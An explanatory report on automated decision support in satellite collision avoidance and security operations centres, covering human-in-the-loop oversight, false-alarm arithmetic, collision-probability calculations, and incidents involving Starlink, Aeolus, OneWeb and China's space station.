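# AI decision support in space security and cybersecurity: automated decisions and human oversight

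## Which decisions AI supports in space and cyber operations, and what human oversight means

A decision support system is software that scores, ranks or proposes actions that a person may accept or reject. Satellite operators use such systems to decide whether to move a spacecraft out of the way of debris. Military units use them for space domain awareness, which means tracking objects in orbit and judging what they are doing and whether they pose a threat. Network defenders use them to find the few alarms that matter among tens of thousands. Some of this software learns from data and is AI by any definition, but much of it just applies a formula with a threshold. Some systems now act on their own, and a person learns of the action afterwards. The value of human oversight depends mainly on what the software computes, how long the person has to respond, and what other information the person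 can check first.

### Two ordinary shifts

Engineers at the European Space Agency's (ESA) Space Debris Office in Darmstadt, Germany, handle conjunctions, which are predicted close approaches between two objects in orbit. US Space Force squadrons track the objects and send out a "conjunction data message" for each close approach. *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC* (Schaus, Weber and colleagues, 2025) explains that the message gives the time of closest approach, the expected separation, and the estimated position and velocity of both objects, with the uncertainty in each. ESA's software uses this data to calculate the probability that the objects will collide, then repeats the calculation with ESA's own orbit data for its satellite. If the probability is above a set threshold, the software drafts an avoidance manoeuvre. The software relies on orbital mechanics and statistics, with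 no machine learning. For the Sentinels, Europe's Earth-observation satellites, automated alerts go to a dedicated on-call phone, and a person then takes over.

In 2019, a typical satellite in low orbit had hundreds of collision alerts a week. For each ESA satellite, about two alerts a week needed hours of an analyst's time. Teams usually prepared a manoeuvre once the probability of collision passed one in 10,000. ESA (2021) described cases in which a fifteen-second manoeuvre interrupted a satellite's work for eight hours.

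The other shift takes place in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Analysts begin with alert triage, deciding which alerts to close and which to escalate for investigation. In larger centres, a first tier of analysts does this sorting, a second investigates, and a third hunts for intruders that no alert has revealed, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

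*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses data from a security operations centre (SOC) at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The data is valuable because SOCs rarely open their records. The nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day from 2018 to 2022. At 03:42 one night in November 2021, an attacker found a way into a badly configured database server. By 03:44 the attacker had downloaded three files to it, and then used it to scan at least 250 outside machines and try 1,069 logins. The scan triggered one alert and the login attempts triggered another 1,069. Analysts confirmed the malicious download and cut off traffic to and from the server, a step known as containment, which means isolating a machine, account or connection to stop an attack from spreading.

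The two jobs have the same skeleton.

| Step | Satellite operator | SOC analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Conjunction messages, own orbit data | Network logs, reports from individual machines |
| Score | Probability of collision | Rule match, severity or risk score |
| Recommend | A drafted avoidance manoeuvre | Close, escalate or contain |
| Decide | Go or no-go | Accept, reject or look further |
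| Act | Send commands to the spacecraft | Block an address, isolate a machine |

Scoring determines much of the outcome before a person is involved, even though the table makes "decide" look like the human step. An event that scores below the threshold never reaches a person, so nobody can overrule the result.

Space operations also depend on cybersecurity because satellites are run from networked computers on the ground, which need defending. ESA's new collision-avoidance system has a web interface that its engineers can use from a phone, which is convenient but also a typical concern for a SOC. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) reports ransomware attacks on 25 space-sector organisations in 2024. In both fields, work is growing faster than the workforce. By 2023, the US squadron that watches for conjunctions was generating about 600,000 messages a day, three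 times the 2020 rate, according to the German Aerospace Center (DLR) page *Collision avoidance*.

### Rules, classifiers, language models, agents

In these fields, "AI" covers several kinds of software, which differ in what a reviewer can check. A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote in advance, such as ESA's reaction threshold or the patterns that set off the Illinois alerts. Anyone with access can read the rule and see why it fired.

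A machine-learning classifier learns its condition from examples. In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues worked with a neural network trained on 200 go/no-go decisions by DLR analysts. To refine it, they had analysts at five organisations judge the same 30 high-risk conjunctions and explain their choices. Real collisions are too rare to serve as examples, so such a model learns to reproduce analysts' decisions, which may be wrong. Products often combine the types. *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) presents an ESA-backed tool that computes collision risk by fixed methods, uses machine learning to predict how the warnings will develop, and recommends a manoeuvre. In cybersecurity, much research covers classifiers, but Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset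 of their 87 core studies drew on working SOCs.

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text, can summarise an incident or explain an obscure command. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert triage, cites work by Singh and colleagues which found that analysts have mostly used these models to understand alerts and have made the final judgements themselves. A fluent explanation is useful, but it is hard for a tired analyst to question during a night shift.

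An AI agent is an AI model that calls tools to carry out a task in several steps. *REFINE* describes one such design, CORTEX, in which several specialised agents divide up the triage of an alert. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, has explored putting agents on board US military satellites to manage close encounters with other spacecraft. Someone reviewing an agent's work has to judge both the result and the choices that led to it, including where the agent did and didn't look.

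### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come in large part from the debate over autonomous weapons. A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. Out of the loop means that no person takes part before the action. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, acknowledges that these phrases are appealing as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes.

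If an analyst in the loop does not respond, the system takes no action and the debris or intruder keeps coming, but if the analyst is on the loop, the system goes ahead with the action it selected.

These labels fit individual decisions better than whole systems or organisations. In Illinois, people decided whether to cut off the database server, but from 2020 a router also blocked some hostile addresses in real time without human involvement. Many satellite operators keep an analyst on call to decide whether to manoeuvre, while SpaceX's Starlink satellites use a probability threshold to make that decision automatically. They made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres between November 2024 and May 2025.

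People also use these terms too loosely. Brookings quotes advice from the UN's space office to keep humans in the loop where signals travel quickly, and on the loop for deep-space missions where real-time intervention is impossible. But a person who cannot intervene in time is not on the loop in any useful sense, and can only set limits beforehand and make corrections afterwards. That may be the best available arrangement, but calling it "on the loop" overstates how much control the person has.

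### When a human check is real

A person who must approve every action may still have no real influence on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, argues that approval is little more than a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change the outcome. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write, defend and test software, adds competence and vigilance, and gives a measurable sign for each condition. For satellites and security operations centers (SOCs), a real check depends on time, independent information, authority and skill.

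Time is the easiest to measure, because we can compare how long a competent reviewer needs with how long the situation allows. A conjunction often leaves days for review, but the Illinois attacker began downloading files two minutes after getting in. Where there is too little time, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that people set limits in advance on what the machine may do, rather than pretend to approve each action.

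Independent information comes from a different source than the recommendation it is used to check. ESA's second calculation is an example, though it is only partly independent. It replaces the American figures for ESA's own satellite with ESA's, but both calculations take the figures for the approaching debris from the same American message. If those figures are wrong, both results will be wrong.

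Authority to refuse has to be usable in practice. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) notes that some SOCs judge analysts by the tickets they close. An analyst there is free to keep an alert open, but doing so counts against them.

Operators lose skill if the machine does all the work. ESA certifies its Sentinel team with a theory test and a simulated exercise. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that testing continue, with reviewers occasionally working unaided and faults planted to see who catches them. It also argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing its output.

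During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several of these conditions failed at once in an incident where a human was in the loop throughout. *Technology, Stress and Decision Making in Military Space Operations* (D'Urso and Giosafatto) describes how a Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado aircraft as an Iraqi missile and recommended firing. The operators had very little time, and their training had not taught them to recognise a false alarm by other means. They accepted the recommendation, and both of the Tornado's crew died.

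Psychologists call this automation bias, meaning that people rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It takes the form of errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as with the Tornado, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Before the 2013 data breach at the US retailer Target, the company had bought a detection tool that could delete malicious files automatically, but its security staff had switched that function off. The tool detected the attackers' malware and raised an alarm, which a team in Bangalore passed to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. This looks like aversion in hindsight, but such distrust can't be called a bias without knowing how often the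 alarms are real. Alahmadi and colleagues found that SOCs commonly switch such functions off, because most have learned from false alarms to avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network produces 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. That sounds excellent. It flags 9.9 of the 10 attacks on an average day, and 1% of the 9,990 harmless events, which is 99.9. So about 110 alerts reach the analysts, and the share that are real is

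9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%.

The other 91% are false positives, alarms raised by harmless events. The detector is as accurate as advertised, but harmless events outnumber attacks 999 to 1, so the small percentage it wrongly flags outnumbers the attacks it catches. People who hear "99%" and expect 99 of every 100 alarms to be real are ignoring the base rate, which is how common attacks are.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security, with less favorable numbers. His example was a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag at most one in 100,000 harmless records. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected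 that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

In the 10,000-event example, ten out of eleven alerts are false, so an analyst who closes every alert unread is right 91% of the time. An analyst who reads them all has a little over four minutes for each in an eight-hour shift and usually finds nothing. Analysts therefore learn to pay less attention. They also learn to trust the absence of an alarm, because of the roughly 9,890 events that the detector passes over each day, only 0.1 on average are harmful.

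The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, so that the detector flags only the most suspicious events. But attackers try to look ordinary, and some of their activity will score below the new line. Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms tenfold and catches 70% of attacks:

| Setting | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real | Attacks missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% | 0.1 |
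| Stricter | 7 | 10 | 41% | 3 |

The queue is now much easier to work through, but the team misses three attacks a day instead of one every ten days. These missed attacks are false negatives, real threats that raise no alarm. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a missed intrusion can do far more harm than a wasted investigation.

Real SOCs face worse odds than the example. In Illinois, only about 0.01% of alerts were connected to any successful attack. Better detection alone would not fix that, because many of the other alerts were not mistakes. Benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, made up 49%, and at least 27% were attacks that failed. Sorting these alerts takes knowledge of the organisation. A lower threshold would not have caught everything either, since the network alerts could not have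 revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined.

The same arithmetic applies to satellite operators, who accept it more openly. If the computed probabilities are right, an operator who manoeuvres when the chance of collision is exactly one in 10,000 will, on average, make 9,999 unnecessary manoeuvres for each collision avoided. A few hours of lost data matter far less than a destroyed satellite and the debris it would leave.

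Their false negatives can arise when the uncertainty about a satellite's position grows so large that the calculation spreads its possible positions over a wide space, which lowers the probability of a collision. A low probability can therefore mean that the position is poorly known, not that the satellite is safe. ESA's engineers had this problem while lowering the retired Sentinel-1B satellite, because they made large manoeuvres twice a week and learned their exact effect only hours afterwards. They added a worst-case calculation that shifted the satellite along its path and adjusted the uncertainty, within ranges they had seen in practice, to find the highest plausible risk. Schaus and colleagues report that this calculation led the team to change one set of manoeuvres because of a conjunction that the normal method would not have flagged. Another time, it led them to warn the flight controllers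 of a danger that never materialised.

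## Starlink's automatic collision avoidance

SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet constellation, leaves decisions about avoidance manoeuvres to software on its satellites, whereas ESA's analysts decide on each one. People set the probability threshold and can watch the results, but nobody approves individual manoeuvres. The process that NASA and SpaceX engineers have published uses orbital mechanics, a probability calculation and a fixed threshold, with no machine learning, although some press coverage has called the system AI.

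### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

The process begins with the US Space Force's catalogue of tracked objects. Operators add an ephemeris for each of their satellites, a table of its predicted positions over time that should include any planned manoeuvres. Each Starlink satellite calculates its own position and regularly sends it to the ground, where SpaceX's system turns it into an ephemeris with an estimate of the uncertainty.

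Every eight hours, a Space Force squadron screens these ephemerides against the catalogue. The software draws an imaginary box around a satellite, moves the box along the predicted path, and issues a conjunction data message for every object that enters it. SpaceX uses a large box, so each satellite receives messages about many nearby objects that it would meet only if it changed course.

The remaining steps happen mostly on board. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a paper by NASA and SpaceX engineers among others, give the timings:

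1. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and projects its path 48 hours ahead.
2. If it is going to drift out of its assigned slot, it plans a correction.
3. It checks the resulting path against the conjunction messages.
4. If a conjunction is too risky, it changes the path and checks again, until it finds a path that passes.
5. It sends the new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity, and SpaceX publishes a new ephemeris for the next screening.

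A satellite in its working orbit can revise its routine manoeuvres until twelve hours beforehand. After that, only the collision-avoidance software may change the plan. The limit is three hours for satellites climbing to their working orbit or descending at the end of their lives. Manoeuvres usually follow within about five hours of the final plan. Sometimes avoiding one conjunction creates another later, and the satellite has to manoeuvre again.

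Newman and Hejduk (2024) warn in *Automating Maneuvers* that the collision probability is often not enough to judge the risk. An analyst also considers the geometry of the encounter and the quality of the tracking data on the other object, because a manoeuvre planned on poor data can make the approach more dangerous. The analyst can wait for another observation or telephone the other operator. The planned manoeuvre then goes through screening to check that it doesn't create a new conjunction. Newman and Hejduk advise allowing 16 hours for this, in case the plan misses one eight-hourly screening and has to wait for the next. A Starlink satellite that moves five hours after settling its plan may finish manoeuvring before other operators have seen its new path.

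SpaceX partly makes up for the missing judgement by moving its satellites at a much lower collision risk than the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. Starlink's threshold was 1 in 100,000 in 2021 and is now 3 in 10 million. Operators choose these thresholds themselves. Breaking Defense (2022) found that the United States then had no national threshold and no rule about which of two active satellites should move.

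### How the probability depends on the data

Two objects in low orbit typically cross at several kilometres a second, so their paths are almost straight during the encounter. This reduces the problem to two dimensions. Imagine a flat plane at right angles to their relative motion, with one object at the centre and the other somewhere nearby, its exact position uncertain. If the uncertainty is much larger than the objects, the probability of collision is approximately

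P ≈ R²/(2σxσy) · exp(−½(dx²/σx² + dy²/σy²)).

- P is the probability of collision.
- R is the combined radius, meaning the radii of the two objects added together. They touch if their centres come closer than this.
- dx and dy are the predicted miss distances along the two axes of the plane.
- σx and σy are the standard deviations of the predicted miss along those axes, with the uncertainty of both objects included. The true value is within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time.
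- exp is the exponential function, which here makes the probability fall quickly when the predicted miss is large compared with the uncertainty.

The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve and are independent along the two axes. It multiplies the height of that curve at the point where the objects would meet by πR², the area in which they would touch.

Take a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss of 500 m along one axis, with the same uncertainty σ in both directions:

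| Uncertainty σ | R²/(2σ²) | Exponential factor | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻²² | effectively zero |
| 200 m | 0.00125 | 0.044 | 5.5 in 100,000 |
| 354 m | 0.0004 | 0.37 | 15 in 100,000 |
| 2,000 m | 0.0000125 | 0.97 | 1.2 in 100,000 |

If the uncertainty in the objects' positions is 50 m, the predicted miss distance of 500 m is ten standard deviations and nobody needs to move. At 200 m, a Starlink satellite would move, but most operators would not move theirs. The collision probability for this miss distance peaks at an uncertainty of 354 m, where it passes the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. At 2,000 m, the probability is less than a quarter of its value at 200 m, only because the operator knows less about where the objects are.

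ESA added its worst-case calculation for Sentinel-1B because of this effect. The exponential factor in the formula can't be greater than 1, so the probability can never exceed R²/(2σ²). For objects of this size, once the uncertainty is above about 700 m, even a predicted direct hit is given a probability below 1 in 10,000. With Starlink's threshold, a predicted direct hit would still trigger a manoeuvre until the uncertainty reached about 13 km. The low threshold therefore keeps the system responsive when the tracking is bad, as well as adding a general margin of safety, but it also leads to a great many unnecessary manoeuvres.

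### 207,152 manoeuvres in six months

SpaceX reports on its constellation twice a year to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses communications satellites in the United States. *SpaceX Gen 1 and Gen 2 Semi-Annual Reports* (Goldman, 2026) lists 65,137 manoeuvres by first-generation satellites and 142,015 by the second generation from December 2025 to May 2026, a total of 207,152, or about one every 76 seconds. *SpaceX* (de Selding, 2021) gives a total of 2,219 for the six months to May 2021. SpaceX now has many more satellites and moves them at a much lower probability of collision, so the ninety-fold increase doesn't mean that orbit has become ninety times as dangerous.

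It is hard to tell how many collisions these manoeuvres prevented. If each had been made in response to a risk of 3 in 10 million, the expected number of collisions prevented over the half-year would be 0.06. Many of the risks must have been higher, but the filing doesn't give the individual probabilities. It also mentions extra criteria based on miss distance, so some manoeuvres may have been made in response to risks below 3 in 10 million.

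The ten active satellites that Starlink avoided most often accounted for 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5% of the total. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, caused 1,809 of them, about ten a day. SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times, and its own satellites usually moved. Outside standing agreements, other operators' satellites moved fewer than 20 times to avoid a Starlink satellite.

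In the filing, SpaceX complains at length about other operators' data. Many provide no ephemeris, no estimate of its uncertainty, or no reliable contact details. Some publish a path only when they plan a manoeuvre or after radar has revealed a dangerous conjunction. Some ephemerides SpaceX has received predicted that satellites in stable circular orbits would fall to Earth, and others were less precise than stated. According to SpaceX, Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details.

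SpaceX has a commercial interest in saying so, since it wants the FCC to impose the same reporting on its competitors. But the formula shows why the complaint matters, and so do the failures that the company had to report. In 22 cases, a manoeuvre did not bring the risk down to its target. SpaceX puts all of them down to the incoming data:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
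| Newly launched satellites not yet properly tracked or screened | 5 |
| Temporary outage of Space-Track, the US military's data-sharing site | 3 |
| Missing or inaccurate ephemeris from another operator | 2 |

Five of the radar cases involved a single object with large protruding booms. In the five launch cases, satellites entered Starlink's orbits after launch screening had ended but before regular tracking had begun, a gap that can last from a day to several weeks.

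Twenty-two failures against 207,152 manoeuvres is a very good record, though the company classified the failures itself. The count can also include only conjunctions that somebody noticed. If the data on an object were too poor for the system to detect a risk, there would be no target to miss, and so no failure to report.

### Stargaze and the five-hour warning

SpaceX has started producing its own tracking data with a system called Stargaze. Satellites carry star trackers, small cameras used to determine the satellite's orientation from the stars, and other objects sometimes pass through their view. Stargaze collects about 30 million of these sightings a day from nearly 30,000 cameras and combines them into orbit estimates. According to *Stargaze*, SpaceX's announcement of the system, screening takes minutes, compared with the industry standard of several hours. SpaceX offers the results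 free to operators who submit their own ephemerides, which improves the operators' data but also makes them more dependent on SpaceX.

The announcement describes an encounter in late 2025, when a Starlink satellite was due to pass another operator's satellite at a distance of about 9,000 m. Five hours before the closest approach, the other operator, which was not sharing its ephemeris, manoeuvred its satellite, and the predicted miss distance shrank to about 60 m. Stargaze detected the change and issued new conjunction messages. Within an hour of the detection, the Starlink satellite had planned a manoeuvre that brought the risk back to zero.

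SpaceX argues that it might have failed to avoid the danger if observations had been less frequent, if screening had taken longer, or if a human had needed to approve the response. The argument about screening is convincing because the standard process, with one screening every eight hours, could have detected the change only after the satellites had passed each other.

The argument about human approval is weaker. If Stargaze detected the manoeuvre promptly, about four hours remained when the new plan was ready. As a rule of thumb, a small burn along the direction of flight moves a satellite along its orbit by three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. Moving it 1 km in four hours therefore takes a change of about 2.3 cm a second, which rises to about 2.6 cm a second after a half-hour review. An analyst already at a desk could have approved the manoeuvre with only this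 slightly larger burn. But if the analyst had to be woken up, or the pager failed, approval might not have come in time, and a rule requiring it would have left the satellite on its original course.

SpaceX could afford to have people approve every manoeuvre. At ten minutes each, reviewing 207,152 manoeuvres in half a year would take about 34,500 hours, or roughly 38 full-time analysts. But they would be approving one manoeuvre after another, nearly all of them harmless, using the same data as the software, so the check would soon become a formality. Analysts would be more useful reviewing unusual cases, such as a nearby satellite that suddenly changes course or an object with contradictory tracks. The Starlink satellite should still be able to manoeuvre on its own if nobody responds.

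People have supervised the system. In 2019, SpaceX said that controllers on the ground double-checked the satellites' decisions. By August 2021, it was telling the FCC that the satellites planned manoeuvres without human input and that people oversaw them as an added safety measure, which puts those people on the loop. Neither statement makes clear how much they can check before a manoeuvre begins.

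Stargaze doesn't track every object in the public radar catalogues, as Starlink acknowledges in its user documentation, *Stargaze*. It was already in use when inconsistent radar data caused twelve of the failures in the July 2026 filing, so it evidently hadn't solved that problem. It also can't detect a manoeuvre until the manoeuvre has begun, and only the operator can announce one beforehand.

### Aeolus in 2019

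An operator can plan around a piece of debris because nobody controls its path. When both objects can manoeuvre, each operator also has to know what the other will do. ESA faced this problem in late summer 2019, when US data showed that the agency's wind-measuring satellite, Aeolus, might come close to Starlink 44 on 2 September.

According to ESA (2019), its team contacted SpaceX on Wednesday, 28 August. Within a day SpaceX replied that it had no plans to move its satellite. On Thursday evening, the collision probability passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and the team prepared a manoeuvre to raise Aeolus by 350 m. By Sunday the probability was about 1 in 1,000, so ESA decided to go ahead and sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, about 45 minutes before the predicted encounter, and made contact as expected about half an hour after it.

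SpaceX said it had missed messages about the rising collision risk, although some reports said it had refused to move its satellite. According to the company's explanation in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, its team last exchanged emails with ESA on 28 August, when the probability was about 1 in 50,000 and both sides thought a manoeuvre unnecessary. The probability later rose to about 1 in 600, but a bug in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept the Starlink operator from seeing the messages about it.

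The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night* reports that SpaceX had disabled the automatic system on Starlink 44, because at the time the company used it only in working orbits and was lowering this satellite as a test. The failure was therefore in the manual process, which had people in the loop on both sides, but one side didn't know there was a decision to make.

ESA was able to act safely because it knew from SpaceX's earlier reply, which had looked unhelpful, that Starlink 44 would stay on its path. ESA's head of space safety said nobody was at fault, called coordination by email archaic and asked for more automation. In 2021, ESA's director of operations was more critical, calling the incident a close call in which coordination had not worked very well, though he said SpaceX had been very cooperative since.

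### OneWeb in 2021

The automatic system was central to the dispute with OneWeb, a rival internet constellation. In early April 2021, a newly launched OneWeb satellite was climbing past Starlink-1546. OneWeb said early US military estimates gave a miss distance of about 60 m and a 1.3% chance of collision.

According to SpaceNews, OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, first told The Verge that SpaceX had switched off the automatic system on its satellite so that OneWeb could manoeuvre safely. He later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision, and had switched the system off for that reason.

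SpaceX agreed that it had switched the system off, but said that OneWeb had asked it to. The fact sheet that Goldman (2021) sent to the FCC gives a chronology. On 2 April, SpaceX told OneWeb that the Starlink satellite could manoeuvre and that its automatic system was working. In a call that evening (17:30 UTC), SpaceX offered to manoeuvre manually, but both sides agreed to wait for the next conjunction message. In a second call less than two hours later, SpaceX still recommended waiting. OneWeb needed more time to prepare a manoeuvre, so it decided to move its own satellite and asked SpaceX to turn off the Starlink satellite's automatic system, which SpaceX did.

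OneWeb stood by its statements and denied SpaceX's claim that it had offered to retract them. But it gave no alternative timeline, and McLaughlin's first account is consistent with SpaceX's. SpaceX's explanation for why automatic avoidance was switched off is more credible. It also makes practical sense, because OneWeb's manoeuvre was safe only if the Starlink satellite stayed on its expected path.

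It is harder to settle whether the encounter was dangerous. SpaceX pointed out that the satellites passed more than a kilometre apart, which proves little because OneWeb's satellite had already moved by then. A better argument that it was not dangerous is that, before the manoeuvre, a new conjunction message put the collision probability below the usual thresholds. However, SpaceX's own figures for the period of the talks were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, above the level at which Starlink satellites then moved.

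The 1.3% estimate was probably due largely to bad uncertainty data. According to SpaceX, OneWeb acknowledged that the uncertainties in its ephemerides were too low. Understating uncertainty can raise the calculated probability enough to cause a false alarm. With a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss of 60 m, the formula gives a probability of about 1% if the uncertainty is 50 m, but only 2 in 10,000 if it is 500 m.

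The episode also showed that fast automation lets an operator decide later, which is an advantage regardless of its accuracy. Starlink satellites typically manoeuvred about 12 hours before an encounter, so SpaceX could wait for better data, while OneWeb had to commit earlier. When two operators face the same conjunction, the slower one may have to move because it runs out of time first.

### China's space station

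In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites that year (United Nations, *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021 from the Permanent Mission of China*, 2021). The first satellite, Starlink-1095, had come down from about 555 km to 382 km, close to the station's altitude, before the encounter on 1 July. The second, Starlink-2305, was manoeuvring continuously on 21 October. China said it did not know the satellite's "manoeuvre strategy" and found the errors in its orbit hard to assess, so it moved the station to protect the crew. China also reminded other states that governments are responsible for their private operators in space.

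The United States rejected the complaint in a reply, the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 28 January 2022* (2022). The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) quotes its main points. The United States said US Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either case, so it had sent no emergency notification. The United States also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact it or SpaceX beforehand. China's foreign ministry said Chinese authorities had emailed several times and received no reply. According to Space Daily's *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (2022), the ministry added that the United States had no right to set the threshold for an emergency on its own.

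Neither government published a miss distance. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks satellites from public data, confirmed both approaches and estimated that each would have been within about a kilometre if the station had not moved. NASA uses a box 50 km long, 50 km wide and 4 km deep to decide which approaches to the International Space Station deserve attention, and a kilometre is well inside it. An object inside the box isn't necessarily likely to collide, so both governments may have described the same encounter correctly. Silverstein (2023), in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*, suggests that they may have differed in their tolerance for risk, instruments or methods of analysis. In another case that year, European analysts put the chance of a collision between two dead objects at one in five, while others put it at one in fifty.

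McDowell also noticed that Starlink-1095 seems to have made a small avoidance manoeuvre in July, at around the same time as the station. If so, both spacecraft moved to avoid each other, apparently without any contact between their operators. It turned out well, but neither operator could have known in advance that the other's manoeuvre would help.

SpaceX was already supplying its satellites' predicted paths to the US military for other operators to use. The complaint about an unknown manoeuvre strategy remains because operators can use these paths to see where a satellite is due to go if nothing changes, but not what its software will do if they move their own satellite first.

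### Two satellites that dodge into each other

Suppose two satellites are due to meet at the same height. Each calculates that raising its orbit by 300 m will leave a safe gap, assuming the other stays where it is. If both make this move, they will still meet, but 300 m higher.

Hejduk and colleagues warn that this could happen between two highly automated constellations. If both plan their manoeuvres only a few hours ahead and new paths take eight hours or more to pass through screening, neither operator can know what the other's satellites are about to do. Agreeing that one side will always dodge isn't enough, because the other might make a routine correction at the same moment and move into its way. They conclude that the problem can't be solved with the existing process.

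The paper compares the danger to the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, because the Russian satellite was defunct and could not manoeuvre. But the danger follows from the timings and doesn't depend on a precedent.

Under an agreement between NASA and SpaceX, SpaceX is responsible for all avoidance manoeuvres between their satellites, while NASA publishes its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours in advance and keeps to them. This works, but it prevents NASA from changing course at short notice, and two constellation operators that both want that freedom can't use the same arrangement. When other operators' satellites pass through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX often splits responsibility by time instead. The other operator is responsible well before the encounter, and SpaceX takes over shortly before it, so that SpaceX can still act if the other operator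 has failed to.

NASA wanted a better way to coordinate because it was about to launch Starling, four small satellites that also manoeuvre automatically, and their shared rocket was originally going to release them in the middle of the Starlink constellation. After the satellites completed their main mission, NASA and SpaceX used them to test a new coordination method.

A ground service checks each new ephemeris against those of the other participants in less than a minute, whereas the military process runs every eight hours. The service also keeps a shared list of dangerous conjunctions. Each one starts with the status "none", meaning nobody has taken responsibility. An operator can then mark it as "claimed", which commits it to submitting a new, safe path. It can also mark the conjunction as "refused", for instance because its satellite has a fault or there is too little time left. If one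 side refuses, the other knows at once that it has to move.

The designers first considered stricter rules. The service could have rejected any path that created a dangerous conjunction, but this would have put the burden on whichever operator submitted the next update, and operators could have avoided work by updating less often. The designers also considered having a central authority decide who moves, but it would have needed detailed information about every constellation, and they thought it unlikely that operators from different countries would all accept its orders. They settled for voluntary claims with a public record that licensing authorities can inspect afterwards.

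Under the test plan, engineers would lower the threshold for action far below the normal level so that they could practise on encounters that were not dangerous. Human monitors had switches to stop the automated process and were to handle any serious conjunction manually. NASA reported in March 2025 that Starling had used the service to accept responsibility for manoeuvring, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre by itself, resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite.

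This shows that the handover works when one side takes responsibility for the maneuver and the other stays on course. NASA's report doesn't say how often the team tried it, or what happened when messages arrived late or both sides wanted to move. The designers also didn't solve a problem that OneWeb had faced. An operator that can decide 12 hours before an encounter can always wait until one that needs 24 hours has committed to moving. The designers expect licensing authorities to issue guidance on how to share the burden fairly.

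### When avoidance reaches its limit

Fast coordination helps active satellites avoid each other, but debris can't coordinate. As debris increases, each satellite needs more tracking and calculation. *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) explores what happens if the capacity for this work runs out. Its mathematical model drastically simplifies orbit to study one mechanism.

In the model, each satellite can process conjunctions only at a limited rate, and has to deal with each one before the moment of closest approach. As the number of fragments grows, the satellite misses more of these deadlines. The probability that it fails to avoid a potential collision is

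α(q) = α₀ + (1 − α₀) · q/(q + Q).

Here q is the number of fragments, α₀ is the failure rate when there are almost none, and Q measures the capacity for avoidance. If α₀ is 5%, the failure rate rises to 52.5% when the number of fragments equals Q, and approaches 100% as the number grows further. Most earlier models treated the failure rate as constant.

A rising failure rate creates a feedback loop, because each collision produces fragments that make the next failure more likely. For some launch rates, the model then has two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot. If launches increase past a tipping point, orbit moves to the high-debris state. To reverse this, launches have to fall below their earlier rate, to a level at which the high-debris state is no longer stable.

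More reliable manoeuvres help postpone the tipping point but make recovery harder. In one example, cutting α₀ from 10% to 0.5% raises the launch rate at the tipping point by more than half, but launches must then fall by 39%, rather than 15%, to escape the high-debris state. The amount of debris is a poor warning sign because it stays low for a while after the launch rate has become unsustainable.

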